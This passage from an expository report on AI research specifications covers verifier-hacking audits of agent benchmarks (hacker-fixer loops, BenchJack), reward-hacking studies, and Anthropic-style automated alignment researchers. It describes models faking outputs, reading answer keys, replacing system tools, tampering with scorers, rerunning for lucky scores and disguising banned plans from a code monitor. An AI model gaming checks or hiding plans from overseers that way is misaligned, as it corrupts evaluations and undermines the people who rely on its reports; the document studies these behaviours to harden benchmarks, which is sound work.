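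Attempts by agents can partly replace the missing solution, because each attempt shows one way to read the task. BenchGuard prompts its auditor to treat an agent's program as evidence of how someone might interpret the instruction, without assuming that the program is correct. Several attempts by different models would also add the disagreement signal, even if none of them were correct.

A wrong target is much harder to find by reading. In the constructed honesty task, the repaired criterion contradicts nothing else in the specification, but a model that recognises the test still passes. The 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench and the 24 issues in BIXBench all concern whether a task matches its own description or gives enough information, and none is a wrong target.

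An auditor could still catch some wrong targets if the specification includes the goal as well as the criterion. Auto Benchmark Audit's definition of a grading flaw covers tests that don't fit the stated objective. An auditing model that reads "make the model more honest" next to a test of factual knowledge could probably object that knowing a fact differs from being willing to state it. To notice that a model could pass by recognising the test, the auditor would at least need a goal that requires honesty when the model doesn't think it is being tested. Someone who writes that goal has already seen most of the problem.

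Reading a task can reveal some loopholes but may miss others. Auto Benchmark Audit's rubric includes a check for tests that accept trivially wrong solutions, but one of the four Terminal-Bench 2 issues it missed entirely came from leftover installation files that let an agent cheat. One miss is weak evidence, but an auditor that only reads has to imagine how an agent could cheat, whereas other audits have an agent carry out the cheat.

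## Searching for loopholes by trying to cheat

In an audit by attack, auditors instruct an agent to pass a task's verifier without doing the work. Each success exposes a loophole that they can repair. This is stronger evidence than a flag from a model that has only read the task, because the attempt passed the verifier. The difficult part is deciding whether the attempt was cheating.

### Three models attack 1,860 tasks

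Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to attack 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. The models were asked to find shortcuts and could see each task's instruction but not the verifier's code. A language model read the transcripts and judged 3,632 of the 4,848 passing attempts (75%) to be hacks. These hacks covered 409 tasks, or 22% of the total. The team manually checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no false positives.

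In most of the other passing attempts, the model solved the task properly. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) published the hacks as a dataset, with a count for each model. Although it was told to cheat, Opus 4.6 solved the task properly in 1,027 of its 2,146 passing attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 38 of 1,533.

*Terminal Wrench* describes a two-round search for hacks. More than 40,000 first attempts turned up 395 suspect tasks, which the team then attacked more thoroughly. The 4,848 passes come from the second round, so the 75% figure doesn't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

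The 22% figure is also uncertain. The April dataset assigns the same 3,632 hacks to 331 tasks, and an earlier version of the study, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), assigns them to 323. The count for Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 13 of its 89 tasks in that June paper to 47 in the October one, and the October paper's account of the audit doesn't explain the change. Roughly a fifth of all the tasks were hackable on any of these counts, but the share for Terminal-Bench 2.0 could be 15% or 53%.

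Bercovich and colleagues sorted the hacks into classes, and one hack can belong to several. These are the most common:

| Class of hack | Number of hacks |
|---|---|
| Passes the tests but contains no real logic | 2,243 |
| Fakes the expected output | 1,071 |
| Meets the letter of the instruction but not its intent | 849 |
| Reads the verifier's code or an answer key | 529 |
| Replaces system tools | 428 |
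| Uses a trivially simple method that happens to pass | 339 |
| Alters data that the verifier relies on | 322 |

Some of these classes exist because the criterion is too weak. In one task, a script that was supposed to diagnose failing disks guessed each disk's health from its file name, and the verifier accepted the reports. A stricter test would fix that. Replacing system tools, by contrast, is a security problem, and the fix is to isolate the verifier from the agent.

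Whether a transcript belongs in the "trivially simple method" class depends on what the task's author wanted. A simple method might satisfy an author who needs a working result but would not satisfy one who is testing a skill. A language model made this judgment for thousands of transcripts.

### How the repair loop works

Zeng and colleagues first separate the verifier from the agent. Their software runs the task's reference solution, records which files it changes, and builds a list of files to copy into a fresh environment where the verifier runs. Anything else the agent altered stays behind. A solver then checks that the task can still be done, and the team drops tasks that fail this check. The loop that follows has four steps:

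1. **Attack.** A model gets the instruction, the verifier's full code and the list of copied files, and tries to cheat. It has three attempts per round. Another model judges whether a passing attempt was a hack or honest work.
2. **Repair.** A fixer model studies the hack and edits the verifier, the agent's environment or the list of files. It cannot change the instruction. It also sees the reference solution and some honest solutions that its repair must not break.
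3. **Check.** A reviewer model blocks edits that hide or weaken the tests. Every stored honest solution has to pass again, and a fresh solver that sees only the original instruction has to complete the task. If any check fails, the fixer learns why and tries again.
4. **Repeat.** The next attack targets the repaired task. The loop runs for up to 15 rounds and usually stops early if all three attacks in a round fail after at least one accepted repair.

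The fresh solver matters because stored solutions cover only approaches already tried. One task was to write a command-line program that classifies images. The fixer shortened the list of copied files, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. The fresh solver then wrote a valid program that failed because it needed a file no longer on the list. The fixer restored that file and kept its new defences.

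Repairs also reveal further loopholes. On a task about making a GPU program faster, the attacker first tampered with the stored reference answers and later with the reference program. After repairs blocked both, the attacker did the real computation when the verifier was checking answers but skipped it when the verifier was measuring speed. After five repairs, three attacks in a row failed, and the loop labelled the task robust. Claude Opus 5 then found another way to mislead the speed measurement.

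### Repairs by a weak model, attacks by a strong one

Today's models have to write the verifiers that tomorrow's agents will try to cheat. To imitate this, Zeng and colleagues had a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, do the attacking and repairing, and then tested the results against GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are the shares of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks:

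| State of the tasks | Honest attempts | Attacks without help | Attacks with known hacks as hints | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Verifier separated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After the full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The team chose tasks that Luna could both solve and hack, so the first row makes the whole benchmark look easier to cheat than it is. The drop from 69.9% to 12.1% is still large, and the loop barely affected honest attempts.

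The results in the last column are less encouraging. When Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, it still hacked 72% of the tasks at least once in three attempts after the full loop. Its success rate per attempt fell to 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen, so additional rounds helped less and less. A research agent that can read its own success criterion is in much the same position as this attacker.

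Luna's repairs worked as well as they did because Luna could also read the verifier's code, which partly made up for its weakness as an attacker. When the team withheld the code from Luna, Opus 5, which still had it, succeeded 91.2% of the time.

The earlier study by Zhong and colleagues reported an apparently complete success on KernelBench, a set of tasks on writing fast GPU programs. Repairs by Gemini 3 Flash cut Opus 4.7's success rate at cheating from 61% to 0%, but Opus 4.7 couldn't see the verifier. In the October study, Opus 5 also scored 0% on KernelBench after the repairs when it couldn't see the verifier's code, but 81.1% when it could. The repairs had left some loopholes that the attacker did not find without the code.

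The loop cost $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task, excluding some of the calls to judging models. According to Rajan, people spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, or about 50 minutes for each of the 480. They were also fixing other defects, so the comparison is rough, but the loop seems cheaper for tasks that a program verifies. Neither method removes every loophole. Rajan later attacked 100 of the tasks in the repaired benchmark and found hacks on 23.

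### BenchJack and flaws that no patch removes

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that looks for a way to cheat on a whole benchmark at once. It has a coding agent map how the evaluation works, scan it for known kinds of flaw, and write an exploit that runs through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit may use only information and actions that a model would have in a normal run. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task.

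Two of the tool's eight classes of flaw concern what the tests check, namely weak text matching and gaps in the scoring logic. The other six concern protection:

- the agent and the evaluator share an environment;
- the answers are within the agent's reach;
- the evaluator runs code that the agent controls;
- text in the agent's output can manipulate a model acting as judge;
- the evaluator trusts output that the agent could have altered;
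- the agent has permissions it doesn't need.

After one round of patches, almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks from scratch, it found that only four of the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. Testing a patch by rerunning the old attack therefore overstates how well it works.

Wang and colleagues ran three rounds of attack and repair on the four benchmarks with better designs. The share of hackable tasks fell below 10% on all four and to zero on two. The other benchmarks had deeper problems that require a redesign, such as running the agent and the evaluator in the same process. The October study supports this, since removing the separation step did more damage than removing any other part of the loop.

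BenchJack reports its results as the share of tasks that can be hacked. The same kind of coding agent did both the attacking and the patching, so a share of zero means only that this attacker found no more hacks. A patch that rejected honest solutions along with the hacks would also score just as well on this measure.

### Why the way of confirming a loophole changes the count

BenchJack rated nearly all of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks hackable, while the other two audits put the share at 15% and 53%. Much of the gap arises because BenchJack could study the evaluator and exploit one weakness that all the tasks share, whereas the three models in the other audits worked on one task at a time without seeing the verifier. The audits also use different methods to decide whether a passing attempt is a hack.

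The audits of the 1,860 tasks relied on a model to judge the transcripts, and its judgement depends heavily on what the attacker writes down. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score transcripts for suspicious behaviour, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. It caught 82% of hacks when it could read the attacker's reasoning, and 44% when it saw only the actions and their results. The attackers in the audits had been told to cheat and had little reason to hide it, but an agent that cheats without being asked may be less open.

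Rajan confirms hacks by running them. Each programming task has a known correct fix, so he can run the attacker's patch and the correct one on the same inputs and compare the results. The first version of his paper, in June 2026, reported that 28.6% of 49 tasks were hackable, because Claude Sonnet 4 had passed the tests on 14 of them. On three of those tasks, though, the only patches that passed were the correct fix. Rajan had counted honest solutions as cheating, and the corrected rate is 22.4%. (This figure has nothing to do with the 22% in the larger audit.)

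The mistake is easy to make, because the shortest patch that passes is often the right one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to write hacks without seeing the correct fix, and 31% of its passing patches turned out to be that fix. Here is how the hackable share of the same 49 tasks depends on the attacker and the definition:

| What counts as hackable | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
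| Some patch passes the tests | 28.6% | 65.3% |
| A passing patch behaves differently from the correct fix | 22.4% | 57.8% |
| It differs on a case that the task describes | 8.2% | 21.8% |

The last row is the strictest, since a patch can differ from the correct fix on some unusual input and still be a reasonable solution. All six figures describe the same tasks, yet the most lenient is eight times the strictest. A hackability rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the attacker used and how the hacks were confirmed.

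Running the code still leaves some judgement to the model. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the inputs for comparing the patches, so it could have missed a difference. Running the code also doesn't show whether a difference matters. In a coding agent's training data, 60.7% of 873 patches that passed their tests behaved differently from the official fix on some input, and 19.4% did so on a case the task described. Opus 5.5 judged only 6.9% to be wrong fixes. In 15 of the cases it considered harmless, the agent's patch followed the task description more closely than the official fix did.

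### Does an audit predict which loophole a model will use?

This kind of audit lists loopholes that an attacker can find when told to look. A model in training isn't told to look for them. It gets a reward for whatever passes, and it will only learn a trick that it sometimes produces by chance.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with a small model that learned mathematics from a language model judge. They multiplied how often the small model already produced each kind of empty answer by how often the judge accepted it. As a made-up example, suppose the judge accepts trick A 90% of the time and trick B 60% of the time, but the model produces A in 0.5% of its answers and B in 2%. Over 1,000 answers, A earns 4.5 rewards and B earns 12, so the model should learn B first, even though the judge accepts A more often.

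In 12 of the 36 main training runs, the model learned to exploit the judge. Multiplying the judge's acceptance rate for each trick by how often the model already used that trick correctly predicted the first trick in all 12 runs, while the acceptance rate alone did so in six. So an audit before training can predict the first loophole a model will use, but only if it also measures how often the model already uses each one. Lyu and colleagues tested only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics, and they had to plant the tricks in its earlier training data because it almost never produced them on its own. The prediction also covers only the first trick, and in several runs the model later switched to one that the judge accepted more often.

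Blocking the predicted trick didn't help much. In two 300-step training runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick the model had previously settled on, and it learned a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than it had learned the original. This is a good reason to repeat the repairs in the loop rather than patch only the most likely loophole.

A team can also measure directly whether its agent tends to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants two loopholes in Terminal-Bench tasks, a hidden solution and readable tests, and records whether an agent uses them. No judge has to interpret the transcript, but the method detects only cheating that uses the planted loopholes.

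### What an attack can't find

Attackers look for shortcuts, so they can miss a criterion that is simply too loose. Rajan gave a coding agent an hour per task to cheat on a benchmark of scientific work, with instructions to try at least three kinds of attack. The agent failed to cheat on any of the 61 tasks it finished. He then took correct results from 40 tasks, damaged them in known ways, such as scaling the numbers or adding noise, and sent them to the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. The agent had finished four of those five tasks without noticing the weakness.

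A team writing research specifications could use this method without a language model's help. In the constructed honesty task, for example, the team could take answers from a model it believes is honest, replace some with half-truths, and see whether the lie count changes.

### How repairs can narrow the task

Every repair adds a condition, and a condition that blocks a cheat can also block an unusual honest solution. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop without the checking step, attacks with the verifier's code succeeded slightly less often, 57.5% of the time instead of 63.1%. But the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 91.2% to 71.2%, so comparing the verifiers on attacks alone would have favored the worse one.

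Even with these checks, the full loop cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate from 92.5% to 84.5% on SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks. The stored solutions come mostly from weaker models and the fresh solver is also a weak model, so the checks don't protect an approach that only a stronger model would think of. That may not matter much for setting up a web server, but in research an unexpected approach is sometimes the valuable one.

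The fixer can't edit the instruction, so the written task stays the same while the criterion changes. After fifteen rounds, the two may no longer describe the same problem. In the honesty task, for example, a repair might require every answer to be at least 20 words long to block refusals. A model that truthfully answers "No" would then fail, and the people who delegated the task might never read the rule that caused the failure.

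### Research problems without a verifier

The loop needs a program that applies the success criterion, a reference solution, and a model that can solve the task honestly. Zeng and colleagues kept only 155 of 241 SETA tasks, because the others failed the check on the reference solution or Luna couldn't solve them. An open alignment problem would fail for the same reasons, and without saved honest solutions nobody could tell whether a repair had made the problem impossible.

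Research with open-ended output, such as a plan or an argument, may have no verifier to attack. A rubric is the closest thing to one, but to tell a successful attack on it from a good answer, someone first has to write down what an honest answer may claim, as Qin and colleagues did. Writing this down is a large part of specifying the problem.

Even so, a team could look for loopholes in its own draft specification before serious work starts. For the honesty task, it could tell an agent to get the lie count below 10 without making the model more honest. A current agent would probably produce the model that refuses everything, and might produce the one that recognises test questions. The team could see how the agent trained the second model from the agent's record, but not from the model's answers to the 100 questions. It could then add both models to the list of known invalid solutions.

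## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, and who chose their problems

Most open alignment problems have no verifier, but public benchmarks can serve as one for some known kinds of misbehaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave ten such problems to research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents looked for training methods that make small open models behave better. People wrote nearly all of the specification, so the study shows what agents can do once a problem has been specified.

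The three researchers had already published the study on Anthropic's alignment blog under a less cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

### The specification

Each run covers one failure. The ten are sycophancy (giving way to a user's stated belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. This is what the agents received, and who chose it:

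| Part | What the agents received | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One failure, described as a specific behaviour | The researchers |
| Setup | An open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters | The researchers, who took the usable model with the most room to improve |
| Success criterion | A combined score on three to five benchmarks | The researchers, mostly from other groups' benchmarks |
| Limit on lost capability | No significant drop in general knowledge, maths or instruction following | The researchers |
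| Permitted means | About 30 minutes of training on one GPU, with no benchmark data and no text from a larger model | The researchers, with a model checking the code |
| Final checks | A hidden benchmark and conversational audits | The researchers, with a model inventing and scoring the conversations |
| Training method and data | Nothing fixed | The agents |

The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closes:

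closed share = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

For instance, the untrained model scored 0.577 on one hallucination benchmark. A method that raised this to 0.70 would close 0.123 of the 0.423 gap to a perfect score, or 29%. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The best sycophancy method closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, but its geometric mean was only 26.4%, which implies about 8% on the third. An ordinary average would have been around 36%, obscuring the weak third result.

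The specification also covers invalid solutions. The agents' briefing states that refusing, hedging or rejecting everything can't raise the score, and a separate list for the cheating monitor includes tricks such as tampering with the scorer or reporting the luckiest of many runs.

Chen and colleagues checked the benchmarks by hand. For each candidate, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses, looking for wrong labels and cases where the model had misunderstood the test. They covered ten failures, each with three to five benchmarks plus a hidden one, which makes 40 to 60 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. That is about 2,000 to 3,000 items to read, not counting the candidates they rejected. They don't report how long this took, but models saved them little of that time.

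### How a run worked

Four Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and the leaderboard, chose a method and described it in a short paper before training anything. One monitor checked the code for banned steps, and another checked that the paper matched the code. Each agent then trained the model, submitted it and received its scores. The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve but never saw the test questions.

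The papers are needed because agents produce far more methods than people could check by rerunning them. Freezing each paper before the results come in also prevents an agent from inventing a rationale afterwards.

When Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy problem with tighter rules, the results depended heavily on which training methods the agents could use. With only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, the agents' best method closed 4.5% of the gap using data they made themselves and 6.0% using public data. When they could also train the model towards its own less biased answers, they closed 18.7%, and with no such restrictions they closed 26.4%. These are single runs on one failure, but a team that had allowed only supervised fine-tuning might have concluded that this model's sycophancy could hardly be fixed.

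### What the agents achieved

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also held when the researchers applied a leading method to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

The hidden benchmark tests a fairly narrow kind of transfer because Chen and colleagues required it to probe the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents were working on. They point out that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different mechanisms, so a fix for one may not fix the other. For deception, the agents worked on MASK, which does not cover deception by omission. A method could therefore score well on MASK and still fail to prevent half-truths.

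The audits used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model invents a scenario and converses with the model under test. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs. The selected methods scored better than the untrained models on almost every failure and length of conversation. For two of the failures, the researchers also audited methods from lower on the leaderboard:

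| Failure | Untrained model | Near the bottom | Lowest tenth | Middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement came from moving from the bottom to the middle of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods on each of two failures, so they can't say whether the benefit levels off. If it does, the second half of a long run mostly improves the proxy.

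Instruction following got worse with all ten winning methods, and on five failures it fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points. The capability limit disqualifies a method only if its 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the untrained model's, which takes a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points at these sample sizes. The researchers say the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. An agent that maximises one score under a limit on another has no reason to stay well within the limit, so whoever sets the limit should choose a loss they would accept.

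Combining several benchmarks mattered because gains on one often didn't carry over to others. When one team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but on two benchmarks it hadn't seen, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0%. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues ran three teams with one benchmark each, and almost none of the gains carried over. On two of those benchmarks, the methods that closed the most of the gap had failed a separate check for refusing harmless requests. One trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests, where the check required 58%. This is the blanket refuser from the constructed honesty task, and the agents found it because refusing was the easiest way to score.

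The same thing happened in two larger runs. Twelve agents spent a week on a model with 32 billion parameters and another twelve on one with 72 billion, each scored on ten kinds of misbehaviour at once. On the smaller model, 69 of the 73 rejected submissions had become too ready to refuse. The best rejected submission scored 48.0, and the best accepted one 21.6. Both runs still lowered all ten audit scores. However, the list of misbehaviours differs from the main study's, adding topics such as self-harm and child safety and leaving out power seeking, reward hacking and prompt injection.

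In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of the training.

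### The 39 flagged attempts

After each run, a model scanned the record of every attempt, including the agent's reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious records in full. This process flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating, and none of these became a reported result.

In 26 cases the agent reran the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. One agent correctly called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", and luck affects any leaderboard that ranks noisy scores in the same way. In ten cases the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. Some attempts fall into more than one group. Only one flagged method reached the top three, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

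The rule against copying formats is sometimes hard to apply. The winning deception method trains the model on formatting instructions that a program can check, and its paper cites IFEval, the study's benchmark for instruction following, as the source of that idea. The monitor allowed this because the method used none of the benchmark's items. It flagged another agent with a similar plan, which had worked out how to describe its constraints as generic so that they wouldn't look copied from IFEval. The two cases differ partly in intent, which the monitor could judge only from what the agent wrote.

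The 2.4% figure includes only what the monitor noticed. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more focused on its reward might manipulate evaluations or pick out favourable runs.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, worked under the same rules as the agents, and chose the failure they felt most confident about. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

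The comparison is uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A researcher submitted a written plan, and the team implemented it and trained the model with three random seeds. The researcher never saw a result and couldn't fix anything. The agents received a score after every attempt and could read what the other four had tried. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it is partly due to chance.

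The capability limit widened the gap between the agents and the human ideas. A method that did not pass this check scored zero, but an agent could lower the learning rate and submit again half an hour later. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check and improved the score. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

A fairer test would give the researchers a GPU and the same feedback as the agents for two days, or compare their plans with the agents' first attempts, but the study does neither. The study shows that the search is cheap, though. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model usage, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 cost of eight hours of one researcher's time at the study's rate of $150 an hour. These figures leave out the GPUs and the time people spent choosing and checking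 the benchmarks.

The researchers' ideas were not obviously worse than the agents'. For deception, the best human plan and the best agent method used the same core technique, training the model to give the same answers under pressure as without it. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model learned to correct falsehoods rather than simply contradict whatever the prompt contained.

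### Why starting from human ideas did not help

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that each began with one human researcher's idea with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups performed about equally well. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. The agents explored more widely at first, but that advantage was gone within about 20 methods, and all the teams ended up trying variations on one family of methods.

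Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, which is a stronger claim than their experiment supports. The agents could drop the human idea after a fair try, and every run started with the same survey of methods that people had published. The researchers acknowledge that the test shows only whether it matters who sets the initial direction, not whether human ideas help.

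"Direction" also has a narrow meaning here. The agents worked without human guidance on the solution, but they had received a great deal of it on the problem. The 28 automated researchers proposed ways to train a model to score better on given benchmarks. Nobody asked them whether those benchmarks measured the right thing or whether another failure deserved the effort more. Experienced people had settled both questions before any run began.

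Within each problem, the published literature seems to have largely determined which methods the agents used. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an approach from 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The agents switched techniques on two failures when a different one did better, but in most runs the first approach remained dominant. That approach was the one most prominent in the survey, and neither the agents nor the people running them had to decide that it was worth studying.

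### Problems that already had benchmarks

Chen and colleagues chose failures that are widely studied and that a deployed model could plausibly show. The first reason they list for studying such failures is that public benchmarks make success measurable. They contrast these failures with scalable oversight and with getting a model to reveal what it knows, where success is hard to judge. This is a sensible way to choose a first experiment, but the results therefore come from the part of alignment that was already easiest to specify.

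The researchers next chose a model for each failure. They considered only models that scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every benchmark before training, because a lower score might mean that the model lacked an ability and a higher one would leave little to gain. From these, they took the model with the most room to improve. The people in the comparison were also a selected group, since each had published on one of the ten failures and was likely to think about it in the same terms as its benchmarks.

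Together, these choices limit what the success rate shows, though none of them is a mistake. The agents succeeded on all ten problems, which shows that they can improve small models' scores on failures that people already know how to measure. That result is no evidence about what share of alignment research could be done by agents, because the sample couldn't include problems without a benchmark. This would be true even if every result in the study were reliable.

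The newer title reflects this by dropping "Reliably" and limiting the claim to "well-characterized" failures, a limit that already appeared at the end of the blog version's abstract. Other wording changed in the same direction. The abstract now describes the human methods as "one-shot", and several statements that the methods preserve general capability now say that they largely preserve it. The main results are the same in both versions, so the narrower claim doesn't reflect new evidence against the old one.

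Chen and colleagues note that a failure may lack a benchmark because it is new, or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to test, and that it could still become dangerous in stronger ones. One tool they suggest would generate an evaluation from a few examples of a newly discovered failure. A model would then be writing the success criterion, which would have the same problems as other model-written tests and rubrics, and there would be no earlier benchmark to check it against.

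An earlier Anthropic study shows that people can move a problem into the measurable group. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from the imperfect labels of a weaker one. The setup stands in for scalable oversight, one of the things Chen and colleagues call hard to supervise. The agents could work on it because researchers had invented a metric for it in 2023, called performance gap recovered:

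performance gap recovered = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) ÷ (strong model taught with correct labels − weak model)

This measure has the same form as the closed share in the August study. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, the strong model 75% after learning from it, and the strong model 90% with correct labels, the method recovers half of the gap. Anyone can compute this because the test questions have known answers. People still have to judge whether a method that does well on such questions would also work when nobody knows the answers, and that judgement is most of what made the original problem hard. In both studies, people turned an open problem into a number before agents began work.

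### What may be handed over

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published the main argument against extending this kind of delegation. They assume throughout that the agents are not secretly working against anyone.

An automated alignment programme exists to estimate how likely the next generation of agents is to be scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. People will deploy those agents if the estimate is low enough, so a reassuring estimate must also be accurate.

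Producing it requires fuzzy tasks that people judge badly, such as deciding what a result on a proxy implies about behaviour that nobody can safely observe, or combining pieces of evidence that share assumptions. To illustrate the second with invented numbers, suppose someone starts at even odds that an agent is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 1,024 to 1. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption and amount to one result, the odds are 2 to 1, which leaves a one in three chance that the agent is scheming. Treating the papers as independent would then give a badly wrong conclusion, even if every paper were correct.

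People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the mistakes of agents will be harder to spot:

- **Optimisation pressure.** Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- **Alien mistakes.** An agent might name a file scheming_test.py and so tell the model under test what is going on, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do.
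- **Correlated research.** Agents with the same weights and training data tend to be wrong in the same way.
- **Volume.** More papers mean more hidden connections between them, and more pressure on reviewers to hurry.
- **Arguments people can't follow.** Solutions for very capable systems may depend on concepts that no reviewer understands.

In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes, but alignment researchers can't safely wait for that. The agents would therefore have to do the fuzzy tasks well the first time, and human feedback can't train them to do so if it is unreliable. One alternative is to train agents on easier tasks and predict how far the skill will carry over. The other is to break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues think neither is ready, particularly when the parts depend on each other.

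These arguments concern future systems but use examples from current ones, and nobody has measured whether agents' errors are harder to find than people's. The August study provides some relevant evidence. Its agents converged heavily on one technique per problem, and Claude models filled almost every role, from surveying the literature to approving the code and judging the audits. The researchers required a short paper for each method because there were too many methods to inspect. However, the best human and agent ideas on deception were also alike, so some of the convergence may come from shared literature rather than shared weights.

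Chen and colleagues reply to the argument directly, and they thank Bowkis for feedback on their work. They say their setting is comparatively safe to automate. Their reason in the blog version is that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determines whether a fix works. In the later version, it is that "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" do so, without open-ended human judgement.

The revised wording is more accurate, since language models grade some of the benchmarks and all of the audits. The hidden benchmark addresses the worry about undetected errors within a run quite well, because a method that fails on it fails however plausible the agent's argument or paper is. But someone still had to decide that the benchmarks represent the failure, and that a better score on a small model is a reason to trust a larger one. The researchers leave open whether those decisions were right.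 They describe their evaluations as only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment and say they didn't test whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning.

The two groups disagree less than they appear to in this exchange. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage of automation in which people set the targets and agents optimise against metrics, and they cite the weak-to-strong study as an example. They expect people to do most of the difficult judging at that stage. They warn about a later stage in which agents also produce the metrics.

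Carlsmith (2025) argues for starting with measurable work anyway. People should first automate work whose results can be tested, he thinks, and then use it to improve the methods for checking work that can't be. On this view, choosing easy problems is a problem only if the easy work never helps with the hard work. Fixing sycophancy scores helps little with the hard work. Some of the follow-up projects that Chen and colleagues propose would help more, such as having agents improve protocols for monitoring untrusted AI systems, or train agents whose reasoning reveals more of what they are doing. Both already have benchmarks, so agents could start on them with much the same setup.

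But someone also has to decide when to move from the easy work to the hard work, and how much effort each deserves. In a footnote, Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research as another fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, which includes judging whether a direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. A benchmark can show that one sycophancy method beats another, but not that sycophancy was worth spending the 48 hours on. In the August study, the researchers made this kind of judgement themselves when they chose the ten failures, and they explained it in a few sentences.

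## Whether a model's draft changes what people go on to study

In the August study, people chose the ten failures before any agent started work. A team that asks a model to draft its problem specifications lets the model make part of that choice, and editing the draft may not undo the model's influence. This concern combines three claims that researchers can test separately: that a draft shifts the views of the person editing it, that models' drafts resemble each other and so narrow the questions a field studies, and that people notice neither effect.

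### Writing with an opinionated assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on people's opinions, not on their research. In it, 1,506 adults in the United States replied to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society in one group and that it is bad in the other.

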